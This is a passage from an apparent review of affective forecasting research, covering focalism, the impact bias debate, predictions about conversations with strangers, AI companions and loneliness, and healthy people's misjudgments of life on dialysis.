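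This evidence is weakened by the fact that the same students supplied all the ratings. Students with a favorable impression of California may rate its weather, its museums and its people's happiness highly because of that impression, a halo effect that Schkade and Kahneman acknowledge. Students also rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own. This is a more direct sign of focusing, but the difference was small (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale).

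Nobody in this study moved, and people who hate cold winters may have avoided the Midwest. But this sorting cannot have been thorough, because students in the Midwest were much less satisfied with their winters than students in California were with theirs.

Focusing can also distort self-ratings. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. In their own study, Schkade and Kahneman told half of the students that the survey was about climate, but this mild hint had no effect on how important the students rated each aspect of life.

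### Places and climates that do make a difference

Place may still affect happiness, even though the two groups of students gave equal ratings. Oswald and Wu (2010), in *Objective Confirmation of Subjective Measures of Human Well-being*, used a survey of 1.3 million Americans to estimate life satisfaction in each state. Their estimates matched fairly well (r = 0.6) with an earlier ranking of states by quality of life, which economists had built without asking anyone about their feelings. According to Hamilton College, where Wu teaches, the earlier ranking included sunshine, parks, crime, pollution and the cost of living.

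But California did not come out ahead of the Midwest. Discover's *Louisiana should be the happiest and New York the least* reproduces a life satisfaction ranking in which California is 46th of 51 (the list includes the District of Columbia), between Illinois and Indiana. Ohio is two places above it and Michigan two below. So states can differ in life satisfaction without differing in the way the students expected.

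Other rankings fit the students' belief better. The review *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* cites research that placed the West Coast and Mountain states highest in well-being and the Midwest and South lowest. It also mentions a study of Twitter posts that found Louisiana the saddest state, although Oswald and Wu ranked it first in well-being. Rankings evidently depend heavily on the measure.

The evidence on weather is also mixed. *Association of environmental and sociodemographic factors with life satisfaction*, a study of 27 European countries, found no significant link between climate and life satisfaction after adjusting for people's circumstances. But in the Gallup data described in *How weather conditions affect well-being*, which cover about 1.85 million people, respondents reported less joy and more stress, anger and tiredness when the temperature rose above 21 °C. In *Analyzing Personal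 Happiness from Global Survey and Weather Data*, people in tropical and subtropical cities reported more happiness than people in temperate or cold cities in winter, but not in summer.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people were asked to rate. Weather can make an afternoon more pleasant without affecting how people rate their lives as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman accept that California's advantages make a real difference to people's experience, so their students may have been right about how January feels in California and wrong only about how Californians rate their lives.

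### From winter weather to future generations

Schkade and Kahneman write that, before they turned to California, they wanted to know how well people could forecast what "a specified change in climate" would do to "the well-being of future generations". If people underestimate how well those generations will adapt, they may exaggerate the harm of global warming, which could affect how urgently they want to act. Econlib (2010) published a reaction from a reader who was "shocked" to find this "underlying agenda" in the paper. But Schkade and Kahneman state the motive openly in the introduction, and in the acknowledgments they name their funder, the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities support.

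The conclusion is also more cautious than the word "agenda" suggests. Schkade and Kahneman only "suspect" that people will exaggerate the effect of ecological changes on feelings. They also cite an experiment by Loewenstein and Frederick, in which one group predicted how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years. Another group judged how matching changes had affected theirs over the past ten. The first group predicted much larger effects than the second reported. But nobody checked the predictions against what happened later, and the second group may have underestimated how much the changes had affected them.

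The California results give only weak support for the suspicion about global warming. The students compared two prosperous regions with long-stable climates, but a changing climate can also destroy harvests and homes. The European study that found no link between climate and life satisfaction did find lower satisfaction in regions with a lot of environmentally damaging activity.

This is nonetheless the closest that either line of research comes to a reviewer's task, which is to judge a changed world on behalf of people who are not yet born. A reviewer who focuses on one difference would exaggerate its effect. She may expect people in an AI-planned world to be miserable if she reads that it has no private cars, or delighted for decades if she reads that it has a three-day working week. Schkade and Kahneman note in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that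 really are important. A plan that changes work, family life and government at once may be such a case, because it affects much more of life than a football game or a mild winter does.

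## The 2008 election and everyday moods: how large the error is

In the tenure and football studies, the forecasting question mentioned the event, but the later question was about happiness in general. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that this procedure exaggerates the impact bias.

Suppose a voter has just imagined that her candidate lost. If she is then asks "In general, how happy will you feel?", she may assume the question is about the loss and predict how she will feel when she thinks about it. A month later, a researcher calls while she is cooking and asks how happy she is in general, and she reports her mood on an ordinary evening. Her forecast looks far too gloomy, even if she correctly predicted how she would feel when thinking about the loss.

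Focalism would produce the same gap, but in this case the voter understands that the question is about her general mood and wrongly expects the election to dominate it. A voter who misreads the question may be correctly answering a different question from the one researchers meant to ask. Researchers have to vary the question to tell these two explanations apart.

### Two questions about Obama's victory

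Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, 439 students in California, Texas and Washington, DC, filled in a questionnaire. Levine and colleagues analyzed the answers of the 394 who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain. The students imagined that Obama had won a few days earlier. Half predicted how happy they would feel in general, and half how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after the real election, the researchers again divided the students at random, asking some to rate their happiness in general and others their happiness about the result.

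The wording of the question hardly affected the forecasts. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama supporters predicted they would feel 7.43 in general and 7.50 about the result, while McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06.

The later reports depended heavily on how the question was worded. Levine and colleagues expressed the error as Hedges's g, the gap between forecast and report divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Compared with their later reports of general happiness, Obama supporters had overestimated their happiness by 0.48 and McCain supporters their unhappiness by 1.44. Compared with their reports of how they felt about the result, McCain supporters had been about right (0.05), and Obama supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted (0.17).

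Forecasts also correlated much more strongly with feelings about the result (0.89) than with general happiness (0.30). But the higher figure probably overstates the students' accuracy, because it pools both camps, and anyone could have predicted that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's. Also, reading a question about the election makes a student think about it, even if she hasn't done so all day. Her answer shows how she feels when she thinks about the election, but not how often she does.

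In a follow-up, 99 other students predicted how happy they would be in general after their candidate won the 2012 election, then chose between two interpretations of the question. Three quarters said they had taken it to mean how happy they would be when the result came to mind. Only a quarter said they had understood it as intended, to mean how happy they would be for most of the day. Those who misread the question predicted more happiness (7.74 against 7.04). Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the first option repeated more of the question's wording, which may have led some students to choose it.

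### An exam grade and a clearer question

If misreading the question contributes to forecasting errors, a clearer question should reduce them. Levine and colleagues tested this with 181 psychology students at the University of California, Irvine, two weeks before a midterm exam. The students predicted how happy they would be in general during the week after they learned their grade, if it was lower than they expected, as expected or higher. Half of them first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Because they had just rated their feelings about the grade, these students were unlikely to mistake the question about general happiness for another one about those feelings.

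On the exam, 77 percent of the students got a lower grade than they expected. The table shows forecasts and later reports of general happiness, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Grade | Usual question: forecast | Usual question: report | Clarified question: forecast | Clarified question: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected (140 students) | 4.42 | 6.36 | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| As expected (21 students) | 7.81 | 6.45 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
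| Higher than expected (20 students) | 8.27 | 6.55 | 6.78 | 5.44 |

Among the disappointed students, the extra questions reduced the average error from 1.94 points to 0.63. This is the best evidence that the usual procedure inflates the error. Levine and colleagues also found no significant error among the luckier students who answered the clarified question, but there were only 19. The nine who did better than they expected still overestimated their happiness by 1.34 points, not much less than the 1.72 points with the usual question.

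The students with the clarified question also rated how they felt about the grade itself. Those with a disappointing grade had predicted 4.34 and reported 4.04, while rating their general happiness at 6.03. When they thought about the grade, it bothered them about as much as they had expected, but it had little effect on how they felt in general that week.

It is less clear why the extra questions helped. In another sample of 163 students, they cut the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 percent. They also made forecasts for a disappointing grade about 1.5 points milder. But in a mediation analysis, the corrected reading accounted for only 0.14 of those points. Either the multiple-choice options failed to detect much of the misreading, or the extra questions worked mostly in some other way.

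### Eighty-four studies, counted two ways

Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants in a meta-analysis. The average error was 0.55, but it varied with what researchers asked after the event and how soon they asked.

| Question after the event | Average error (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| General, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
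| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Only the first of these averages differs clearly from zero. The third is too uncertain to count as evidence of accuracy, since it comes from few studies and its interval extends almost to 0.8.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that Levine and colleagues had left out many studies that contradicted them, used a faulty classification and miscoded some of the studies they included. They also said the averages mixed ordinary conditions with conditions designed to shrink or reverse the error. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied to each point in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*.

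Excluding the special conditions raises the error for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53, which is clearly above zero. Levine and colleagues answered that, with only seven studies in that group, a result can easily cross the significance threshold.

The argument about coding partly concerned the spring break study, in which students overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings. Levine and colleagues treated a vacation as a good event, so the two overestimates evidently offset each other, and the study entered the meta-analysis with an error of 0.00. Wilson and Gilbert counted both overestimates as exaggeration. That fits the ordinary meaning of impact bias better, but Levine and colleagues fairly complained that Wilson and Gilbert applied the rule only to this study and not to studies of other events that stir mixed feelings. Wilson and Gilbert's changes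 raised the error for immediate questions about the event from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 if they dropped the disputed studies.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had classed a rating as delayed even if only two minutes or a couple of unrelated questions came before it. Wilson and Gilbert thought this absurd, because people would still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues responded with an experiment modeled on the 1998 one, in which people read a newspaper story about a child's death. This time, they varied how soon readers rated how bad they felt.

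| Group | Average on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 4.92 |
| Report immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| Report after questions about the writing | 3.41 |
| Report after a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

Only the immediate reports were close enough to the forecast that the difference could be due to chance. So short delays matter, as Levine and colleagues had assumed. But the result also supports Wilson and Gilbert, because a forecast that is roughly right for a minute or two is little use for predicting the rest of the day. The job rejection experiment also fits Levine and colleagues' classification awkwardly, because they counted it as delayed even though the women's forecasts were already too gloomy for the moment just after they read the letter.

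Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism could explain the exam results, because the two extra questions may have reminded students of the rest of their week, as the football diary did. Levine and colleagues pointed out that both questions mentioned only the grade, and that students who answered them expected to think about it just as much as the others did. When they repeated the astronaut experiment from the focalism research, a diary made forecasts milder, but it also raised the share of people who read the question as intended from 56 to 68 percent. People who expected to think about the accident made more extreme forecasts, and so did people who misread the question. The diary may therefore have worked partly by making the question clearer.

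Neither side overturned the other's main finding. With Wilson and Gilbert's changes, general questions asked after a delay still produced the largest errors, but the difference between those errors and the errors for immediate questions about the event became much less certain (p = 0.03). Levine and colleagues accepted that the changes gave larger errors for questions about the event, and said they had never claimed that the impact bias doesn't exist. They also conceded that the meta-analysis could not show why the type of question matters, and relied on the election and exam experiments for that part of their case.

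### Ordinary days and small annoyances

The exchange was about absolute accuracy. Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis, which the Association for Psychological Science reported, found that people were better at relative accuracy, though still not good at it. Levine and colleagues put the average correlation between forecasts and later feelings at 0.28 across the reanalysis's 16 studies, so differences between people's forecasts accounted for about 8 percent of the differences between their later feelings. A clinic could use such forecasts to decide whom to call first, but it would often get the order wrong.

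Election and exam days are also unusual. Moeck and colleagues asked their 209 adults to forecast how they would feel on ordinary days, and the question named no event, so nobody could mistake it for a question about an event. The participants made a forecast each day, as well as one for the coming week before the study began. The table compares these forecasts with the feelings they recalled at the end of the day or week and with the average of their ratings in the moment, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

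| Feeling and period | Forecast | Recalled | In the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, next day | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| Unpleasant, next day | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Pleasant, next week | 46.7 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Unpleasant, next week | 39.7 | 31.6 | 23.7 |

Forecasts of pleasant feelings were never off by much, but those of unpleasant feelings were less accurate over the longer period. People predicted 16 points more unpleasant feeling for the week than they reported in the moment, and 8 points more than they recalled at the end of the week. The weekly forecast covered fewer emotions than the later ratings, but the result was the same when the researchers compared only the emotions that appeared in both.

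The daily forecasts also show how well people predict which of their own days will be better or worse than usual. When a participant forecast a day 10 points more pleasant than her usual day, she rated it on average 2.6 points more pleasant in the moment and 3.1 points more pleasant that evening. For unpleasant feelings, the figures were 2.5 and 2.7. Some of this shrinkage is expected because the ratings are noisy. The forecasts predicted differences between people much better. Someone whose forecasts were typically 10 points higher than another person's also felt about 8 points higher. People evidently know their usual mood better than they know which days will depart from it. Ranking plans for a society is closer to predicting those departures, because the reviewer has to predict how far each plan would move people from where they are now.

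The weekly forecasts did less well. They predicted ratings in the moment but not what people recalled at the end of the week, possibly because a programming error left only 157 people in that comparison.

Moeck and colleagues returned to specific events in their second study. Every morning for two weeks, 69 Stanford alumni and college students named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the evening they rated how they had actually felt. They forecast 1.86 for negative feelings and reported 1.71, and they forecast 1.59 for positive feelings and reported 1.76. The events were a little less unpleasant than people feared, which fits the impact bias, but each error was only about 4 percent of the scale. Participants also knew which events would be worse than usual for them.

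The errors may be small partly because the events were minor. An average of 1.86, where 1 means no such feeling at all, leaves little room for a large overestimate. The participants had also made their forecasts only hours ahead, yet a quarter of the evening surveys described a situation that had not gone at all as expected. The researchers excluded 28 cases in which the situation had clearly not happened. Before rating their feelings, participants compared the event with what they had expected that morning, which may have affected the ratings.

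The size of the error also depended on the emotion. When predicting the next day, people overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would feel but were about right on how relaxed and peaceful. For the unpleasant events, they overestimated boredom and anxiety most and predicted sadness and disgust accurately. Patel and Urry, in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, found that recent studies of single emotions had mostly measured high-energy ones, such as excitement and anger, and had almost ignored calm, pleasant ones. If calm feelings are easier to predict, published studies may overstate how badly people predict their feelings on an ordinary day.

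### How strong a feeling will be and how long it will last

The 2012 experiments measured how strongly people felt at one point in time. Levine and colleagues wrote that they had not tested whether people can predict how long a feeling lasts, and that people might still overestimate duration even where they don't overestimate intensity.

Eastwick and colleagues followed feelings over time and found that people overestimated both how distressed they would be at first after a breakup and how long they would take to recover. The 26 breakups came from a group of 69 students at Northwestern University, according to Dr Happy's *Happiness, relationships and the reality of breaking up*. The study is evidence against the claim that people always predict the intensity of their feelings well. Levine and colleagues list it among the studies that found people overestimated their feelings about the event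 itself, but left it out of their meta-analysis because it had combined answers to general and specific questions.

Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Using emotion to guide decisions*, compared the intensity, frequency and duration of emotion in the same people. On Match Day, graduating medical students in the United States learn where they will train for the next three to seven years. Beforehand, 178 students predicted how they would feel on an evening in the week after Match Day, and they later reported how they felt on such an evening.

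| Measure | Forecast | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of happiness about the match (1 to 9) | 7.64 | 7.53 |
| Frequency of that happiness during the day (1 to 9) | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| Share of the day in a happy mood | 69% | 62% |

Of the three errors, only the one in intensity could be due to chance. Among 309 students who voted in the 2020 presidential election, forecasts of intensity were again more accurate than forecasts of frequency or duration.

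The comparison between intensity and duration is imperfect because the intensity question was specific to the match, while the duration question asked generally about being in a happy mood. The duration question also covered only one day, so it can't show how many weeks the happiness lasted. In addition, 95 percent of the medical students thought their result was good news, and those who got a program lower on their list had predicted the intensity of their happiness less accurately.

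The claim that people generally exaggerate how strongly they will feel is therefore too broad. When they predict how they will feel while thinking about a fairly familiar event, the average error is often small, although breakups and job rejections are exceptions. The evidence suggests that people overestimate how long their feelings will last. They got over breakups sooner than they had expected, and football fans thought about the game less than they had expected. But few studies have measured duration separately, and most of those were small or did not distinguish it from general mood.

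Which of these matters more depends on what the forecast is for. Levine and colleagues argue that intensity is often the better guide to a decision. Years after a child's death, parents may feel much as they did before on most days, but that is no reason for them to stop keeping their other children out of traffic. Similarly, a reviewer could have good reason to care how people would feel whenever they thought about a lost freedom, even if they rarely thought about it.

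But people may lean on intensity too much. Carlson and colleagues studied people choosing residency programs, colleges, a presidential candidate and whether to take a summer trip. In all four studies, participants said they relied more on how intensely they expected to feel than on how often or for how long. Carlson and colleagues also cite research in which people's satisfaction with life depended more on how often they felt happy than on how intensely. If reviewers judge societies the same way, they will base their votes mostly on the feelings they can predict best, even though other feelings may decide how satisfied the inhabitants are.

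## Conversations with strangers and AI companions: forecasts with the wrong sign

Most of the errors discussed so far are errors of size, which fits the common view that people can tell whether an experience will be pleasant and misjudge only its strength and duration. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* (Villinger, Wahl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sushi, since people can usually tell in advance whether they will find it tasty or disgusting.

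A forecast has the wrong sign if someone expects a pleasant experience and has an unpleasant one, or the reverse. Two forecasts are in the wrong order if someone expects to enjoy one experience more and then enjoys the other more. Suppose a man expects a party to feel like 1 and an evening at home like 2, on a scale from −3 to +3, so he stays home. If the evening does feel like 2 but the party would have felt like 3, he was right that both would be pleasant but chose the less pleasant one.

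### Strangers on the train

Epley and Schroeder ran ten experiments on trains and buses, in taxis and in waiting rooms for *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (2014). On public transport in Chicago, they asked some commuters to talk to a stranger, some to sit alone and some to travel as usual. According to Scientific American, those who talked had the most pleasant journeys and those who sat alone the least pleasant. A separate group, who only predicted how each journey would feel, expected talking to be the least enjoyable by far. These forecasts were in the wrong order, so someone who followed them would have chosen the least pleasant journey. Those who talked also found their journeys no less productive.

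The order was different in London. In *Hello, stranger?* (2022), Schroeder, Lyons and Epley gave 383 train commuters the same three instructions, but this time the same people forecast their experience before the journey and reported it afterwards. The table shows a combined rating of happiness, sadness and pleasantness, from −3 to +3, where 0 means a normal commute.

| Instruction | Forecast | Report |
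|---|---|---|
| Talk to someone | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Do as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking again felt best, but this time people had expected that. They underestimated how much they would enjoy it by only 0.16 points. They were just as wrong about doing what they usually did. They rated that 0.41 points better than normal, perhaps because they were getting a £10 gift card for taking part.

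The London forecasts may be too favorable to talking. Commuters heard their instruction and could withdraw before making a forecast. Eleven percent of those asked to talk withdrew, compared with 1 percent of those asked to sit alone, so some of the people who most dreaded a conversation probably never made a forecast.

Schroeder and colleagues had also changed the question by accident. In Chicago, people imagined trying to have a conversation, while in London they imagined having had one. To see whether this mattered, they gave another 148 London commuters one wording or the other. Those who imagined succeeding predicted 1.00 for the conversation, and those who imagined trying predicted 0.48. Forecasts for sitting alone were about 0.2 with either wording. So the change of question explains only part of the difference between the cities. The Chicago forecasters had expected talking to be worse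 than sitting alone, and even the Londoners who imagined trying did not.

Only 14 percent of commuters in the main London experiment said they regularly talked to other passengers, which is puzzling if they expect to enjoy it. Schroeder and colleagues think people fear being turned down. The 148 commuters guessed that a quarter of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk. In Chicago, people guessed about 40 percent, but everyone approached was willing, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*. Participants chose whom to approach, so this doesn't mean everyone on the train would have talked. The London commuters therefore seem to have been roughly right about how a conversation would feel but wrong about whether they would get one. That is closer to what Wilson and Gilbert call misconstrual, imagining the wrong event, than to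 a mistake about feelings.

Regular conversations with strangers might not stay pleasant. The British Psychological Society pointed out that the Chicago studies involved isolated chats, while a daily commuter may keep quiet for fear of getting stuck with the same person every morning. In London, people told to talk rated their chance of talking to someone the next day at 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. That was higher than the 0.58 among people who had done as usual, but still too low to suggest much change of habit.

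### A racist remark and a job interview

*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment in which people expected a strong feeling that did not appear at all. The psychologist Kerry Kawakami and colleagues recruited 120 volunteers of various races, none of them black. Half sat in a room with two actors, one black and one white, who they thought were other participants. On the way out, the black actor bumped the white actor's knee. The white actor then either said nothing, made a disparaging remark about black people or used a racist slur. The other volunteers only heard about the scene and imagined being there.

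These forecasters expected either comment to upset them badly, but the people who heard one were no more distressed than those who heard no comment. The people in the room also had to choose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task, and 63 percent chose the white actor. Between 10 and 20 percent of the forecasters said they would. Another group made similar forecasts after watching a video of the scene filmed from the witness's position. In that group, 17 percent said they would choose the white actor, while 73 percent of the people who were there did.

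The forecasters expected a large difference between hearing a slur and hearing nothing, but there was none. This error does not quite count as a wrong sign, since nobody enjoyed the remark. However, the forecasters did predict the opposite of the choice most people would make when picking a partner.

As in the dating game study, one group made the forecasts and another lived through the scene. Yong doubts that people were just giving the respectable answer, because both groups were under the same pressure to do so. But the pressure wasn't quite the same, since a forecaster could reject the white actor without rejecting someone in the room. Yong suggests that the witnesses may have brushed the remark aside as a joke, which would be a case of immune neglect, or that unconscious bias affected them more than they realized. Kawakami said in YFile, York University's news site, that people don't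 think of themselves as prejudiced and expect to take action against a racist act.

The forecasters in Woodzicka and LaFrance's harassment experiment made a different mistake. They expected anger, but women in the real interview mainly felt fear. Both feelings are unpleasant, so a researcher who recorded only whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant would have counted these forecasts as correct. Yet many of the forecasters did not foresee that women in that position would answer every question.

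In *Confronting intergroup bias*, Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019) reviewed research on targets and witnesses of racism and sexism. They concluded that people often overestimate how much racist and sexist acts will affect them.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

AI companions are chatbots built for friendship or romance, and few people have had much time to learn how using one feels. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had online workers spend 15 minutes on one of several activities in April 2023. One was chatting with Jessie, a talkative character running on a version of GPT-3. Before starting, participants predicted whether they would feel more or less lonely and connected afterwards, and they answered the same questions again at the end. Scores are out of 100, where higher means lonelier and 50 is the midpoint.

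| Activity | People | Forecast | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a person | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People underestimated by about nine points how much the chatbot would help. But they correctly predicted that it would make them feel less lonely, and the four forecasts were in the same order as the four reports. YouTube beat expectations by almost as much, so some of the error may have had nothing to do with AI.

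Another 32 people talked to the chatbot but thought it was a person. They expected 37.7 and reported 25.6, the best result of all. However, they were only the 37 percent who believed the deception, and a chatbot is probably most convincing when the conversation is going well.

The researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, mostly for misidentifying the order of the questions. They report that including these people did not change the results.

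In a second experiment a year later, 314 people talked every day for a week to a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4, and 246 others only predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. The forecasters expected loneliness to fall by an average of 4.4 points per session, and the users reported a fall of 5.9. This difference was significant when De Freitas and colleagues treated each rating from the seven days as if it came from a different person (p = 0.003), but not when they accounted for repeated ratings by the same people (p = 0.17). They suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised people's expectations since the first experiment.

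Experiments with newer models show more clearly that forecasts can rank outcomes in the wrong order. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the strangers were other participants with the same instructions to be supportive.

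Most people chose the AI. Those who chose a human expected much more emotional support from a human than from an AI (d = 1.40, where 0.8 counts as large), but the ones who got a human received less support than they had expected. Those who got the AI instead rated its empathy about as highly as the others rated the human's, so the large advantage they had expected from a human did not appear. They were also more satisfied with the conversation, although this difference was significant only when Shi and colleagues combined the two experiments.

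People who had chosen the AI and got it gave it better ratings than people who had wanted a human and got the AI. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the empathy of the AI's replies, and the scores were equal in both cases. How a conversation felt evidently depended partly on whether people had chosen to talk to the AI.

Other recent work finds that people expect too little of AI. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 participants and found that AI exceeded people's expectations for empathy. In *AI conversation partners exceed expectations and elicit less anticipatory anxiety*, people spoke with humans and with AI agents through the same voice interface. Participants had similar expectations of both, but liked the AI conversations more and felt better after them.

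### Relief now and loneliness later

A companion can relieve loneliness for a few minutes without reducing it in the long run. In the week-long experiment, loneliness fell after each session, but the relief showed no sign of building up. Loneliness also declined from day to day among people who only filled in a questionnaire.

Students in a two-week experiment felt less negative after using a chatbot than after writing in a journal, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. But by the end of the experiment, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, even though the chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners. The students who had texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the experiment ended.

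Over a longer period, the evidence is mixed. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more felt more emotionally isolated later, but the researchers found no such effect on a broader measure of social connection. In a study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Those who discussed personal topics came to prefer AI, and to want humans less, for such conversations. If someone's preferences change in this way, a later report that she is content with her AI companion would not show that her earlier reluctance was a mistake.

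This makes it hard to judge people who expect AI companions to be bad for them. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) found that regular users thought their chatbot was good for their social lives, while non-users thought such a relationship would be harmful. But the users had chosen to have a companion, so they may be people who are suited to one, and the non-users may have been thinking about years with a companion rather than minutes. De Freitas and Shi tested forecasts only up to a week ahead.

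### How much experience helps

In most of these cases, people had to predict a meeting with someone or something whose behavior they could not foresee, and many had little experience of similar situations. Epley blames lack of experience for the errors about strangers, and the best evidence comes from taxi passengers at Chicago's Midway airport. Live Science's *Why You Should Put Down Your Smartphone and Talk to Strangers* reports that 56 percent of passengers in one experiment and 65 percent in another said they would normally talk to the driver. They expected a conversation to improve the ride, while the rest expected it to be unpleasant. When the researchers randomly assigned passengers to talk or keep quiet, talking improved the ride both for those who usually talked and for those who didn't, so only the passengers who usually kept quiet had been wrong.

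Those passengers may differ from talkative ones in more than experience. And two thirds of the people in the 15-minute chatbot experiment had used chatbots before, but as a group they still underestimated this one. (Few had probably used a companion. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, nobody mentioned one.)

The usual view holds up better for familiar experiences. Villinger and colleagues asked 73 adults in Germany how much they expected to enjoy their meals over the coming weeks, then had them rate 2,898 meals and snacks as they ate them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average forecast was 79.9 and the average rating was 80.8. Individual meals differed from a person's forecast by about 16 points on average, but part of that gap was unavoidable because one forecast covered both good and bad lunches. The scale ran from no enjoyment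 to a lot, so participants could not report disgust.

In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) tested predictions about events in people's own lives. They asked 295 people at a university hospital to name something good or bad that would almost certainly happen in four weeks, such as buying a home or having dinner at a mother-in-law's house. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), people predicted an average of 6.99 and reported an average of 7.49 within hours of the event. Those who predicted higher scores tended to report higher ones.

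But people who had been through an event many times did not predict it any more accurately. Christophe and Hansenne also cite a meta-analysis that found no effect of familiarity. These results count against the idea that experience steadily improves forecasts, but people with no experience at all might still forecast worse. Everyone in the study picked an event from their own calendar and knew how it would turn out, unlike the silent taxi passengers and the women in the job interview.

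## Dialysis and colostomy patients: lives judged from outside

In Britain, decisions about which new drugs to pay for depend partly on surveys of the public, according to Loewenstein and Ubel's *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (2008). Respondents say how much money or time they would give up to be rid of an illness that most of them have never had.

People with an illness usually rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. In Sackett and Torrance's 1978 study, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39. Healthy people may misjudge the illness, or patients may exaggerate how well they feel.

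### A week on dialysis

In hemodialysis, a machine filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed, usually three times a week for about three hours. Patients can read or sleep during treatment, and many lead fairly normal lives, but they have to follow a strict diet.

For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pocket computers to 49 dialysis patients in Michigan and to 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. The patients had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. The computers beeped at random times for a week, and at each beep people rated their mood just beforehand from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about 40 times.

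After the week, everyone estimated how much of it they had spent in each mood. They then read a description of life on dialysis and estimated their moods in that life. Most of the healthy people had to imagine having already been on dialysis for at least a year, so they were not just predicting the initial shock. The patients also imagined never having had kidney disease.

| Average mood (−2 to +2) | Patients | Healthy people |
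|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled after the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined, on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined, without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

On average, the healthy people expected to feel bad, but the patients felt good. Riis and colleagues call this a rare case in which people are wrong even about whether the feeling would be good or bad. A misleading description is unlikely to explain the error, because the patients' estimate for the life described (0.63) was close to their estimate for their own typical week (0.61).

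The patients made the opposite mistake, estimating that they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients imagined the temporary joy of getting well instead of an ordinary healthy life. Evidently, people can adapt to an illness without realizing how much they have adapted.

The patients remembered their week accurately, which counts against the idea that they exaggerate. The healthy people remembered theirs as 0.23 points worse than they had recorded. If they are generally too gloomy about moods, that could explain only about a fifth of the 1.08-point gap between their forecast of mood on dialysis and the patients' actual mood.

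Only 35 percent of the eligible patients agreed to take part. Most of those who declined answered a short questionnaire and reported a similar average mood (0.74), although they rated a typical week from memory. The sample also could not include anyone who had found dialysis so bad that they stopped it, because stopping is usually fatal.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Happier Lives Institute describes research by Walsh and Ayton in which healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and people with a chronic illness such as diabetes or asthma rated theirs at 5.9. The healthy people expected those with such an illness to average 3.9. The institute also describes patients who expected a kidney transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by about 15. These were the same people before and after the operation,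 so differences between groups can't explain the error.

Outsiders don't always think an illness is worse than it is. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) reports that people with pain rated it as worse than people without pain did. The researchers had predicted this because pain has no clear outward sign. According to the Happier Lives Institute, people also wrongly expect others to adapt more easily to depression than to paraplegia. So simply making all of outsiders' forecasts more optimistic would not correct them.

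### Remembering a colostomy

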